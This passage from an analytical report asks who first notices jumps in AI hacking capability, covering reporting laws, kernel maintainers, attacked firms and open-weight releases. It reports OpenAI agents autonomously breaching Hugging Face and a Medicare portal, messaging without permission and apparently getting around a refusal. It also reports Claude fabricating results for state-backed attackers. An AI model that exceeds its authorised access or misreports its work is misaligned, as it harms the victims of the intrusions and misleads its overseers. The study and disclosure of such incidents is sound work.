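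The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified testing process, and Fable 5 came out before that process was ready. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a "government-mandated preview" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, although the system was voluntary. The Fable 5 dispute may have made it feel compulsory. One person familiar with the directive told Axios that it amounted to a licensing regime, because companies would not want to defy the White House.

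As part of the settlement over Fable 5, Anthropic promised government partners more early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its technical staff would work alongside government testers. Anthropic also promised to tell officials about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and to share its reports on attackers with them before publishing.

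Anthropic has to judge which models meet that description, which limits how much the promise can reveal about abilities the company has missed. For example, the company took months to report Mythos Preview's skill at cryptanalysis. Government cryptographers might have found that skill sooner, but only if someone had thought to give them the model to test for it.

The US government has since reorganised some of this work. In October 2026, the NSA (2026) announced guidance on how organisations should prepare for and manage incidents. Its Super Intelligence Security Center issued the guidance jointly with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The institute also housed CAISI, so this second centre is probably CAISI under a new name.

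### What the law requires developers to report

Companies give briefings and sign testing agreements by choice. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report certain things, but none requires them to report a new ability as soon as they notice it.

| Law | What must a developer report to the authorities? | Does it reach models used only inside the company? |
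|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, and regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Yes, on terms close to California's |
| EU AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 | That a model has passed or will pass a computing threshold, within two weeks, and serious incidents without undue delay | Mostly not |

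#### California

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Most of the critical safety incidents that developers must report involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. Developers must also report a model that uses deception to escape the developer's controls, even if it has caused no harm, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

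A sudden improvement in a model's ability to write exploits would not by itself meet any of these definitions. But SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. A jump in hacking ability might appear in one of these summaries before the public hears of the model.

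Digital Watch slightly overstates the gap when it says that no binding duty to notify governments existed when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. SB 53 already required developers to send summaries every three months, though to California's Office of Emergency Services rather than the federal agencies that defend national networks. If a developer notices a jump at a random point in that cycle, the state will wait about six weeks on average for the next summary, which is as long as Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the company announced it.

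SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model to outsiders. The largest companies must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in it. Developers can publish the report on the day of release, so it doesn't have to give the state advance notice.

Governments can also learn from employees about an ability that a company keeps secret. If staff who work on safety risks tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, SB 53 forbids developers to punish them for it.

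#### New York

New York rewrote its RAISE Act to follow the approach of California's SB 53. Both laws apply to large developers, define critical safety incidents in much the same way, and cover risks from models that a company uses only internally. New York's shorter reporting deadline helps officials respond to an incident, but it does not make a developer report an ability that has not yet caused one.

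#### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission once they know a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, and they can know this before training ends. The Commission may therefore be the first government body to learn that a powerful model is coming. But as Wei and colleagues' examples showed, the amount of computing doesn't reveal what the model will be able to do.

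Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed a voluntary code of practice that commits them to reporting each model's abilities and risks to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on sale.

Most of these duties apply only when a developer puts its model on the European market. The act's introductory text exempts a model used purely for internal work, as long as that work is not essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. A company could therefore use a far more capable model to speed up its own research for months and have few duties under the act beyond the notice about computing.

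#### The duty that the United States dropped

The United States briefly had a federal rule that came closer to making developers report new abilities. According to Kolt and colleagues, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to give the government the results of tests in which people tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. Developers would have had to hand over evidence of a jump even if nobody had yet been harmed. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, over a year before Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview.

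## Software maintainers and attacked organisations as early witnesses

Unlike developers, evaluators and government testers, software maintainers and attacked organisations can notice what a new model does without having access to it, because its effects reach them. In 2026, Linux maintainers described a sudden improvement in AI before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and an attacked company detected rogue agents before the agents' developer did.

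The maintainer of a popular program receives reports from people who use every company's models, whereas an AI developer sees only how its own models are used. Maintainers also remember what earlier reports were like, and they have to check each new one to decide whether anything needs fixing. But people who report bugs don't have to say which model found them, so a maintainer may notice a jump without learning what caused it.

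### Reports to the Linux kernel

People who think they have found a security flaw in the Linux kernel can report it privately to a small group of maintainers. In March 2026 Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, described how these reports had changed (quoted in Willison, 2026). About two years earlier, the group received two or three a week. Over the previous year the number rose to around ten a week, and Tarreau attributed the whole increase to "AI slop", meaning worthless reports written by models. Since the start of 2026, five to ten had arrived every day. Most were now correct, and the group had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

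Tarreau's figures are rough, but they imply a large change. If slop accounted for all of the earlier increase, only two or three of the ten weekly reports were genuine. Five to ten a day is 35 to 70 a week. Even if barely half of those were correct, the maintainers were getting at least 18 genuine reports a week, at least six times as many as before.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, also saw AI bug reports improve. In an earlier, undated post under the name gregkh, he had complained of several totally false AI reports a week. In an interview published by The Register on 26 March 2026, he said that "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". According to PC Gamer, he added that nobody seemed to know why. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* reports that security teams at the major open-source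 projects often talk to each other, and that all of them were seeing the change. In a thread by the user hanno (2026), someone from curl, a program for transferring data, replied that the project was also receiving many accurate AI reports.

The interview appeared 12 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the maintainers weren't repeating that announcement. But Google had already shown with Big Sleep in 2024 that AI could find real flaws, and Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that models had become useful for cyber operations. The maintainers added evidence from people who had no model to sell and could compare the new reports with years of old ones.

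Maintainers' evidence concerns finding bugs, which is a different ability from writing exploits. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt* quotes new guidance on reporting that the kernel project published in May 2026. According to the guidance, most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary ones, misreported by people who don't understand which bugs give an attacker something new. The article also reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said people who find a bug with AI sometimes send it to the security list as a first reaction. When Tarreau called most reports correct, he probably meant that the bugs were real, not that attackers could use them. If so, the number of correct reports would have provided little evidence about the jump in exploit writing that Anthropic found.

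#### Better models, better tools or more people

Kroah-Hartman suggested that the tools had improved a lot, or that many groups and companies had started looking at once. More people alone would not explain what he saw. People were already using AI to look for kernel bugs in 2025, which produced the slop. If more of them had done so with the same models, maintainers would have received more reports, but roughly the same share would have been wrong. However, the newcomers may have been more skilled, and a security company that discards false findings before reporting could raise the share of correct reports without a better model.

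The timing is consistent with the public release of better models. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models that Heelan used to write exploits in January, came out on 24 November and 11 December 2025, shortly before Tarreau's numbers rose. Kroah-Hartman also tried AI himself, using what he called "a really stupid prompt", and got back 60 problems with a proposed fix for each. He judged about two-thirds of the fixes right, and said that the others still pointed to relatively real problems.

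Kroah-Hartman's crude prompt worked, so a user evidently didn't need much skill at elicitation. In 2025, Heelan had estimated that o3 gave about fifty false reports for every correct one, but he was searching different code for a harder kind of bug, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much models improved. PC Gamer doesn't report which model Kroah-Hartman used, or whether he gave an older one the same prompt. He may have benefited from a better agent program as well as a better model.

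Tarreau also said that every day maintainers were receiving reports of the same bug from two people, possibly using slightly different tools, and that this had never happened before. Greater volume would cause some of these duplicates, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of reports. Ten reports make 45 possible pairs, and fifty make 1,225.

According to the new Linux kernel documentation, several researchers tend to find the same AI-detected bug at once, "often on the same day". The kernel is so large that people searching it by unrelated methods would seldom find the same bug at the same time. They were probably relying on the same few models, which explains the timing better than volume does.

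Mythos Preview is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise, because Tarreau dated the rise to the start of the year and outsiders did not have the model. Kroah-Hartman's "a month ago" does point to late February, almost exactly when Anthropic's staff got the model, and some of their findings may have reached the kernel by March. The most likely explanation is that better models went on sale to everyone, and the models' success probably then attracted more people.

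In hanno's thread, someone asked whether older bug-finding tools would have caught the same flaws. If so, the models would mainly have made an existing ability cheaper and easier to use. That would still be a jump for maintainers, who have to deal with everything people find.

#### A flooded list

The flood of reports has since made the kernel's maintainers less useful as witnesses, because they are now so busy that they will find it harder to recognise another improvement in AI. By May, Torvalds was calling the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", because maintainers spent their time forwarding reports and telling people about existing fixes. Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote in the abstract for a July talk, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, that the kernel's networking code was taking the brunt of the reports.

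The project also now requires people to treat bugs found with AI as public and send them straight to the maintainers of the affected code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. The number of reports reaching the private list after May is therefore not fairly comparable with Tarreau's figures, but outsiders can now see many more of the reports and could count them.

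### Attackers who knew first

Spies and criminals who find a new use for a model have good reason to hide it. In two well-documented cases, they knew what they could do with AI before anyone else did, and a company's monitoring then exposed them.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by GTG-1002, the company's name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. It confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November, about two months after detecting it.

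Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In a case from June 2025, people still directed the whole operation. The company had expected attackers to use AI more, but was struck by how quickly they did so at scale.

GTG-1002 appears to have exploited a capability overhang. It used mostly ordinary open-source hacking tools and built software that let a model already on sale operate them. Anthropic's early access to Claude helped little because the danger depended on software the attackers built later. The company's ability to monitor how customers used its model did help. An attacker running an open-weight model on its own computers would have left no record of use for the developer to examine.

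Anthropic admits that it can see only how Claude is used. It named no victims, and outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90% figure. The company also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. This disclosure makes the account more believable, since a company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably have left it out. Monitoring has continued to find such groups. The malware catalogue Malpedia links 37 of Anthropic's group labels to the company's September 2026 report on misuse.

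On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported a working exploit for a zero-day vulnerability in a popular administration tool. Criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. Google told the tool's maintainers and believes it may have prevented the attack.

Google's researchers had "high confidence" that the criminals used AI both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The exploit was full of tutorial-style explanations, had the tidy layout of a textbook example, and included a severity score that the model had apparently invented. The researchers also argued that the flaw was a logic error, a type that language models detect better than traditional scanners do.

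These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that the model discovered the flaw. A person could have found the flaw by reading the code and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google did not identify the model, though it doesn't believe the criminals used its own Gemini.

Google did not publish when the criminals wrote the exploit or when its own staff found it, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed. Google claimed only that this was the first such case it had identified. The OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), logged a day later, includes a summary marked as AI-generated that is more definite and states that the attack was stopped. Heelan had already shown in January that commercially available models could write exploits for a previously unknown flaw. Google's discovery is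 therefore better evidence that criminals had begun to use this ability than that models had just acquired it.

### Attacks by a developer's own agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during the company's internal work, with no human attacker directing them. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, noticed the intrusion itself, but Services Australia, which runs the national health insurance scheme, Medicare, did not.

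| Event in 2026 | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents carry out the attack | 9 to 13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| The attacked organisation notices | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 11 September, from an OpenAI email |
| OpenAI notices | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public hears | 16 July, but not about OpenAI's role until 21 July | 23 September |

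#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out serious warnings, flagged the break-in. Staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions and concluded that autonomous agents had run the entire attack. They told the police, but still didn't know which model the agents had used.

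Hugging Face noticed a new kind of attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Most of the agents' actions failed, but Hugging Face later wrote, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), that agents bring "a step increase" in how many routes an attacker can try and how fast it can replace those that fail.

OpenAI had evidence much earlier. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that in late May one internal team saw agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages or what they meant. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes the earlier evidence as warning signs, but OpenAI had not recognised what they showed, so it had not yet fully noticed the jump in capability.

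OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July, apparently without suspecting its own agents. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, reports that the company asked Hugging Face the next day to cancel some login credentials the agents had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. OpenAI realised only then that the two incidents were the same. This agrees with iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, whose sources said that OpenAI noticed well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

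The agents had been taking ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test on which Mythos Preview did so well. According to OpenAI, nothing the agents did at Hugging Face improved their scores, so someone who saw only the test results would not have known that they had hacked another company.

The attack also provided evidence unavailable from AISI's simulated networks, because Hugging Face was a real company with staff defending it. But it doesn't show that the agents could defeat strong defences. They broke in over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

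A victim that detects an attack may still struggle to understand it. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, safety filters blocked them because the material looked like hacking. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run themselves. An organisation with less expertise in AI might have detected the break-in without recognising that no human was directing it.

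#### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal while researching medical spending and opened public and non-public files. Services Australia learned of this only because OpenAI told it, 84 days after 18 June (83 if both dates are in Australian time). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the sequence of events using documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

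Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that OpenAI learned of this earlier attack through a review prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack. The review covered billions of agent runs, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company then waited another 29 days before telling Services Australia.

The warning also moved slowly inside the government. OpenAI emailed it to an address for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia opened it for about a day and a half. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the national cyber security centre that day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of it until nine days after the email arrived. The public found out a few days later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the incident in New York, as SBS News'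 *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

Asianet Newsable repeats a description of the Medicare portal breach as the first known case of an AI system breaching a government network. Anthropic had already reported that Claude got into government agencies for the hacking group GTG-1002, so the description holds only for agents that nobody had told to attack. The incident is also poor evidence of a capability jump. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a dated system holding mainly statistics, and quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". The government was worried that the agent had found a way around a refusal.

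Services Australia may have missed the intrusion because there was little to see. Hugging Face faced thousands of actions over several days, many of them clumsy, while the Medicare agent read some files and wrote a small test file to the server. Attacked organisations are therefore more likely to notice noisy attacks than quiet ones. This seriously limits their value as early witnesses, since a more capable model may leave fewer traces.

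## Early access, the number of testers and model openness

Developers might notice a jump first because they have a head start, but outsiders are more numerous. Which advantage matters more depends on how long the head start lasts and how fast each group searches.

### An illustration of the race

The illustrative calculation below uses invented numbers because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a model has one ability that nobody knows about yet. The developer starts searching on day 0 and finds the ability at a rate of *a* per day. The public starts when the model is released on day *H* and finds it at a rate of *b* per day. A rate of 0.05 means a group has about a 5% chance of finding the ability each day until it does, with an average wait of 20 days.

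The developer may find the ability during the head start, when the public can't look. The chance of searching for *H* days and finding nothing is e^(−*aH*), so the chance of finding the ability in that time is 1 − e^(−*aH*). If the developer finds nothing, both sides search together from day *H*. The developer then wins with a probability equal to its share of the combined rate, *a*/(*a* + *b*). Adding the two routes gives

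*P*(developer first) = 1 − e^(−*aH*) + e^(−*aH*) · *a*/(*a* + *b*)

In the three cases below, *b* is 1, so the public needs one day on average, about as long as users took to discover that a model could play chess. The 42-day head start is how long Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the company announced it.

| Developer's rate, *a* | Developer's average search | Head start, *H* | Chance that the developer is first |
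|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 days | 42 days | About 88% |
| 0.005 | 200 days | 42 days | About 19% |
| 0.05 | 20 days | None | About 5% |

The first case resembles an ability that the developer tests for, and the second resembles one that it would find only by luck. The developer has the same head start in both cases but searches ten times more slowly in the second, so it goes from being very likely to find the ability first to being unlikely to. To have an even chance of being first, it would need a head start of about 13 days in the first case and about 138 days in the second.

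Ten times as many users would lower the 88% by less than one percentage point, because in most cases the developer finds the ability before any user can look for it. The number of testers matters when the developer has searched for the ability and missed it.

A head start also delays discovery. In the second case, somebody finds the ability after about 39 days on average, compared with about a day if the developer had released the model at once.

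However, outsiders took one to five months to demonstrate some of the harder abilities of released models. If the public takes an average of 100 days to notice a jump (*b* = 0.01), even the slow developer in the second case has about a 46% chance of noticing it first.

### What the illustration leaves out

The formula treats the searches as independent, but people tend to try similar things. Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he writes that AISLE and Anthropic both searched OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web. The one flaw credited to Anthropic in the April 2026 release was one that AISLE had reported and fixed 63 days earlier. When searches overlap this much, doubling the number of testers does not double the rate of discovery. Testers who use the same methods will also miss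 the same things.

An announcement changes the rates, because everyone then knows where to look. Anthropic described several of Mythos Preview's discoveries on 7 April, and AISLE had published its tests of other models on the same flaws by 9 April. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second attempt, in which Vidoc Security gave GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 an open-source coding agent. We can't infer from either group's speed how long it would have needed without Anthropic's report.

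In practice, discovery rates also change during a search. A developer that has run all its planned tests and found nothing is less likely to find something the next day, unless someone has a new idea. Users may find things faster once one of them builds a better tool. Both effects mean that a long head start helps less than the formula implies.

#### A published model of testing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model the quality of the tests instead of a race between searchers. They place every dangerous ability on a single scale of severity and give the tests a sensitivity, *r*, at each point on it. The tester's estimate is the most severe ability that any test detects. If a model's true level is *L* and the tester wants to know whether it has passed a threshold *T*, then

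*P*(tester detects the crossing) = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*)

where the integral runs from *T* to *L*. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.5 everywhere. A model two units past the threshold then has a 63% chance of detection, and one four units past it has an 86% chance. The estimate will on average be about two units too low.

With constant sensitivity, this is the head-start term with progress in place of time. In the illustration, a developer that keeps searching will eventually find the ability. In the model of Bova and colleagues, rerunning the same tests on the same AI model achieves nothing, and detection improves only if the AI model gets more capable or someone writes better tests. Their model describes a fixed set of automatic tests well, while the illustration better describes people who keep thinking of new things to try.

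If the tests have no sensitivity between *T* and *L*, the chance of detection is zero. CyberGym, for example, had no such sensitivity to exploit writing, because it stops once a program crashes. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests close to the abilities of the best current models and tests for much more severe abilities. The closer tests track steady progress, and the harder ones limit how far a model can advance before anyone detects it.

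Neither calculation accounts for false alarms. The published model also assumes that testers can rank dangers from less to more severe, and that an AI model at one level has no abilities above it. Real abilities are less orderly. Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview's skill at exploit writing months before it reported the model's skill at codebreaking, and it could not have known from any single scale to look for the second after finding the first.

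#### Searching automatically

A developer may be able to discover capabilities faster at little cost. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one AI model invent tasks for another, mark the answers and discard tasks too similar to earlier ones. In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o played both roles. After 5,000 rounds, it had produced 1,330 tasks that it judged new and interesting, in 25 broad groups, for about ten cents each. About 20% of its proposals were still new at the end.

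Reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic marking. They agreed less on the hardest tasks, where a capability jump would be most likely to show. The marking was also slightly too generous. A developer would therefore still need people to check surprising successes.

The method could help with noticing jumps in particular. Lu and colleagues gave the same 1,330 tasks to Llama 3 8B, a weaker model, and compared the scores. A developer could do this with its previous model and look for tasks on which only the new one succeeds. But this would not fix the blind spots of the developer's staff if the task inventor shared them.

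### Four kinds of release

Release is rarely a single event. A company may keep a model to itself, share it with chosen partners, sell access to it or publish its weights (the trained parameters).

| Kind of release | Who can search | With what tools | Who can watch the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | The weights, versions from during training, and versions without safeguards | The developer |
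| Selected partners | Staff and invited organisations | Partners' own software and expertise, within limits the developer sets | The developer, and partners for their own staff |
| Public service | Any customer | Prompts and agent programs, with safeguards switched on | The developer |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | The weights, any tool and further training | Nobody, for copies that people run themselves |

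When a developer uses a model only internally, nobody outside can try it. The developer will be the first to notice a jump in capability, if anyone does, but that might take a very long time. Only the developer can correct its own mistakes, too. OpenAI took weeks to grasp what its agents' unauthorised messages meant, and no customer or outside researcher could have pointed it out sooner by using the same model.

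Selected partners add searchers who know things that the developer doesn't. Suppose the developer searches alone for 42 days at the slow rate of 0.005, partners then join at the same rate, and the public gets the model on day 155. Those dates roughly follow Mythos Preview, and *b* is again 1. The developer would be first a little under half the time, and partners and the public just over a quarter each.

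In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla attributes its rapid progress to much more capable models and much better techniques for directing them and filtering their output. Mozilla knew its own browser and already had people who could judge the results. Anthropic would have had to build that expertise for every program it wanted to test. A partner's success therefore partly reflects the partner's own expertise, which makes it harder to tell how much of an improvement came from the new model.

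A public service gives far more people access to a model, but not always to its full abilities. When AISI and the US testing body CAISI compared leading models' hacking skills in July 2026, they used American closed models with some safeguards disabled. The public versions have those safeguards enabled (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Because safeguards can block a dangerous ability, users may discover it at a much lower rate than their numbers suggest.

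The developer of a public service can learn what its model can do from users' requests, as Anthropic did when it detected the hacking group GTG-1002. So a developer that isn't the first to notice a jump in capability may still find out soon afterwards, if it recognises what its users are doing.

Users may not know whose model they are testing. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, let people try a model under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai later confirmed that the model was GLM-5.3 Flash. An early user could have noticed a new ability without being able to tell anyone which company's model had it.

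#### Why nobody can watch downloaded weights

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can run it on their own computers, and their requests never reach the developer. Nobody has a full list of the copies, and a developer that discovers a dangerous ability can't recall them. A company that hosts an open model could monitor its customers, but others could avoid monitoring by running their own copy.

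AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists monitoring, automatic filters and bans on users among the protections that developers can no longer apply everywhere once a model's weights are public. Training a model to refuse harmful requests has some effect, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily. They can also continue training the model or examine its internal workings, which most closed services don't allow. Honest researchers can therefore look for new capabilities more freely, but it is harder for developers to notice what dishonest ones find.

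The remaining evidence is indirect. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) collected early assessments from security firms within a month of the release of GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for security work close to the standard of the best closed models. A consultant at GuidePoint Security had seen hackers discussing the model on Russian-language forums, though such posts show only what hackers are willing to talk about.

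Governments may also have less warning of open releases. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones yet. But evaluators can test an open model between its launch as a service and the publication of its weights. AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July 2026, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights.

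#### Releasing a model in stages

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It launched the model in August 2026 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after security assessments and work on the safeguards. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that selected partners would get access first and only verified users would get the most sensitive functions. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

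At the rates in the illustration, a developer searching for two weeks would find an ability it tests for about half the time, but one it could find only by luck about 7% of the time. After that, the weights are public permanently. A short delay therefore makes most sense when the developer already knows what it is worried about, as Z.ai did with hacking.

### Abilities that people add after release

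Tom Davidson and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), reviewed ways to improve a model after its initial training. They grouped these into using tools, improving prompts, writing programs that organise the model's work, choosing the best of several answers, and producing better data for further training. To compare the methods, they estimated how much more computing power the initial training would have needed to achieve the same gain.

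Matching the gains from most of the methods through training alone would have taken more than five times as much compute, and for some methods more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. These estimates come from published results rather than new experiments, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. Still, they show why a group that could never afford to train a leading model might be the first to discover a new capability in one.

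The kind of release determines who can make these improvements. Customers of a public service can build tools and agent programs, but the developer decides whether they may fine-tune the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can do all of this without the developer's permission. In both cases, the person who builds the tool is likely to notice the new ability first, because nobody could have seen it before the tool existed.

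Z.ai's own work shows that further training can add a lot to a model. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the company built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 but extended the later stages of training with more tasks and more computing.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
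| ExploitBench (stages of writing an exploit) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (exploits within a two-hour budget) | 29 | 105 |

These are the company's own figures. AISI and CAISI also measured GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, which gives some reason to believe the company's other figures. The gain was far larger on the exploit tests than on CyberGym, as it was with Mythos Preview.

Z.ai said that hacking skill rose faster than it expected as it scaled up this training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another group with enough computing power and expertise could in principle have trained the model further and found the same unexpected rise, and Z.ai would have had no way to see it.

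People can also find new uses for an open model without training it. On 29 October, 76 days after the launch of GLM-5.3, the research organisation Epoch AI reported using the model to turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits. The method took advantage of the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, which tests of a model on old flaws would not reveal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* says that this worked for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

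Because a model's abilities can grow in this way, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their risk assessments when someone discovers significant new information about a released model. If the new assessment finds a problem, a company that runs a closed service can add safeguards or withdraw the model, while a company that has released the weights can only warn people.

### How far open models trail closed ones

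Open models worry governments less than they otherwise might because closed models usually reach a new level of capability first. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch reported that since January the best open-weight models had been about four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones. That is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate for any single model could be wrong by several points, so the average gap is more informative than a comparison of two models.

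AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Opus 4.6, released that February. On simulated network attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. CAISI separately judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI thinks it may slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to improve their results.

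Other measurements suggest a longer delay. In October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind on its index of cyber tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and estimates that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. Developers of open models may be tuning them to well-known tests, which could make a new ability on a public benchmark look more general than it is.

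Open models match closed ones after a delay, so their abilities should often come as no surprise. Kimi K3, which came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, completed AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. Anyone who knew that Mythos Preview had completed it in April had good reason to expect this within the year. Whoever tested the closed model was the first to notice these abilities.

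This warning time is useful only if people know about the closed model. If a developer uses a model internally without announcing it, the public could first see a new ability in an open model that arrives months later. The published lags count from release dates, so they leave out any time the developer spent using the closed model internally before release.

An average lag also does not predict the next jump. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not show whether open models would match the recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open model, GLM-5.3, soon matched Mythos Preview on one test, ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could easily explain.

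GLM-5.3 came out 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the lag on this test was a little over four months. Epoch's figure of 6 to 7 months is longer, but it covers a wider range of tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. But Z.ai, which has the opposite interest, also claims high scores for its model.

### AISLE's test of small models

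Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* challenges the idea that only the largest closed models could do what Anthropic had described. Fort reports giving eight small or inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Each model received the relevant function and some context, so it did not have to search the rest of the program, and it had no tools.

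All eight models, the cheapest of which cost $0.11 per million tokens, found a serious memory flaw that had gone unnoticed for 17 years in the FreeBSD operating system. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder because it depended on how the program compares very large numbers. Only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem. Qwen3 32B assessed the FreeBSD flaw well but classified the OpenBSD code as safe.

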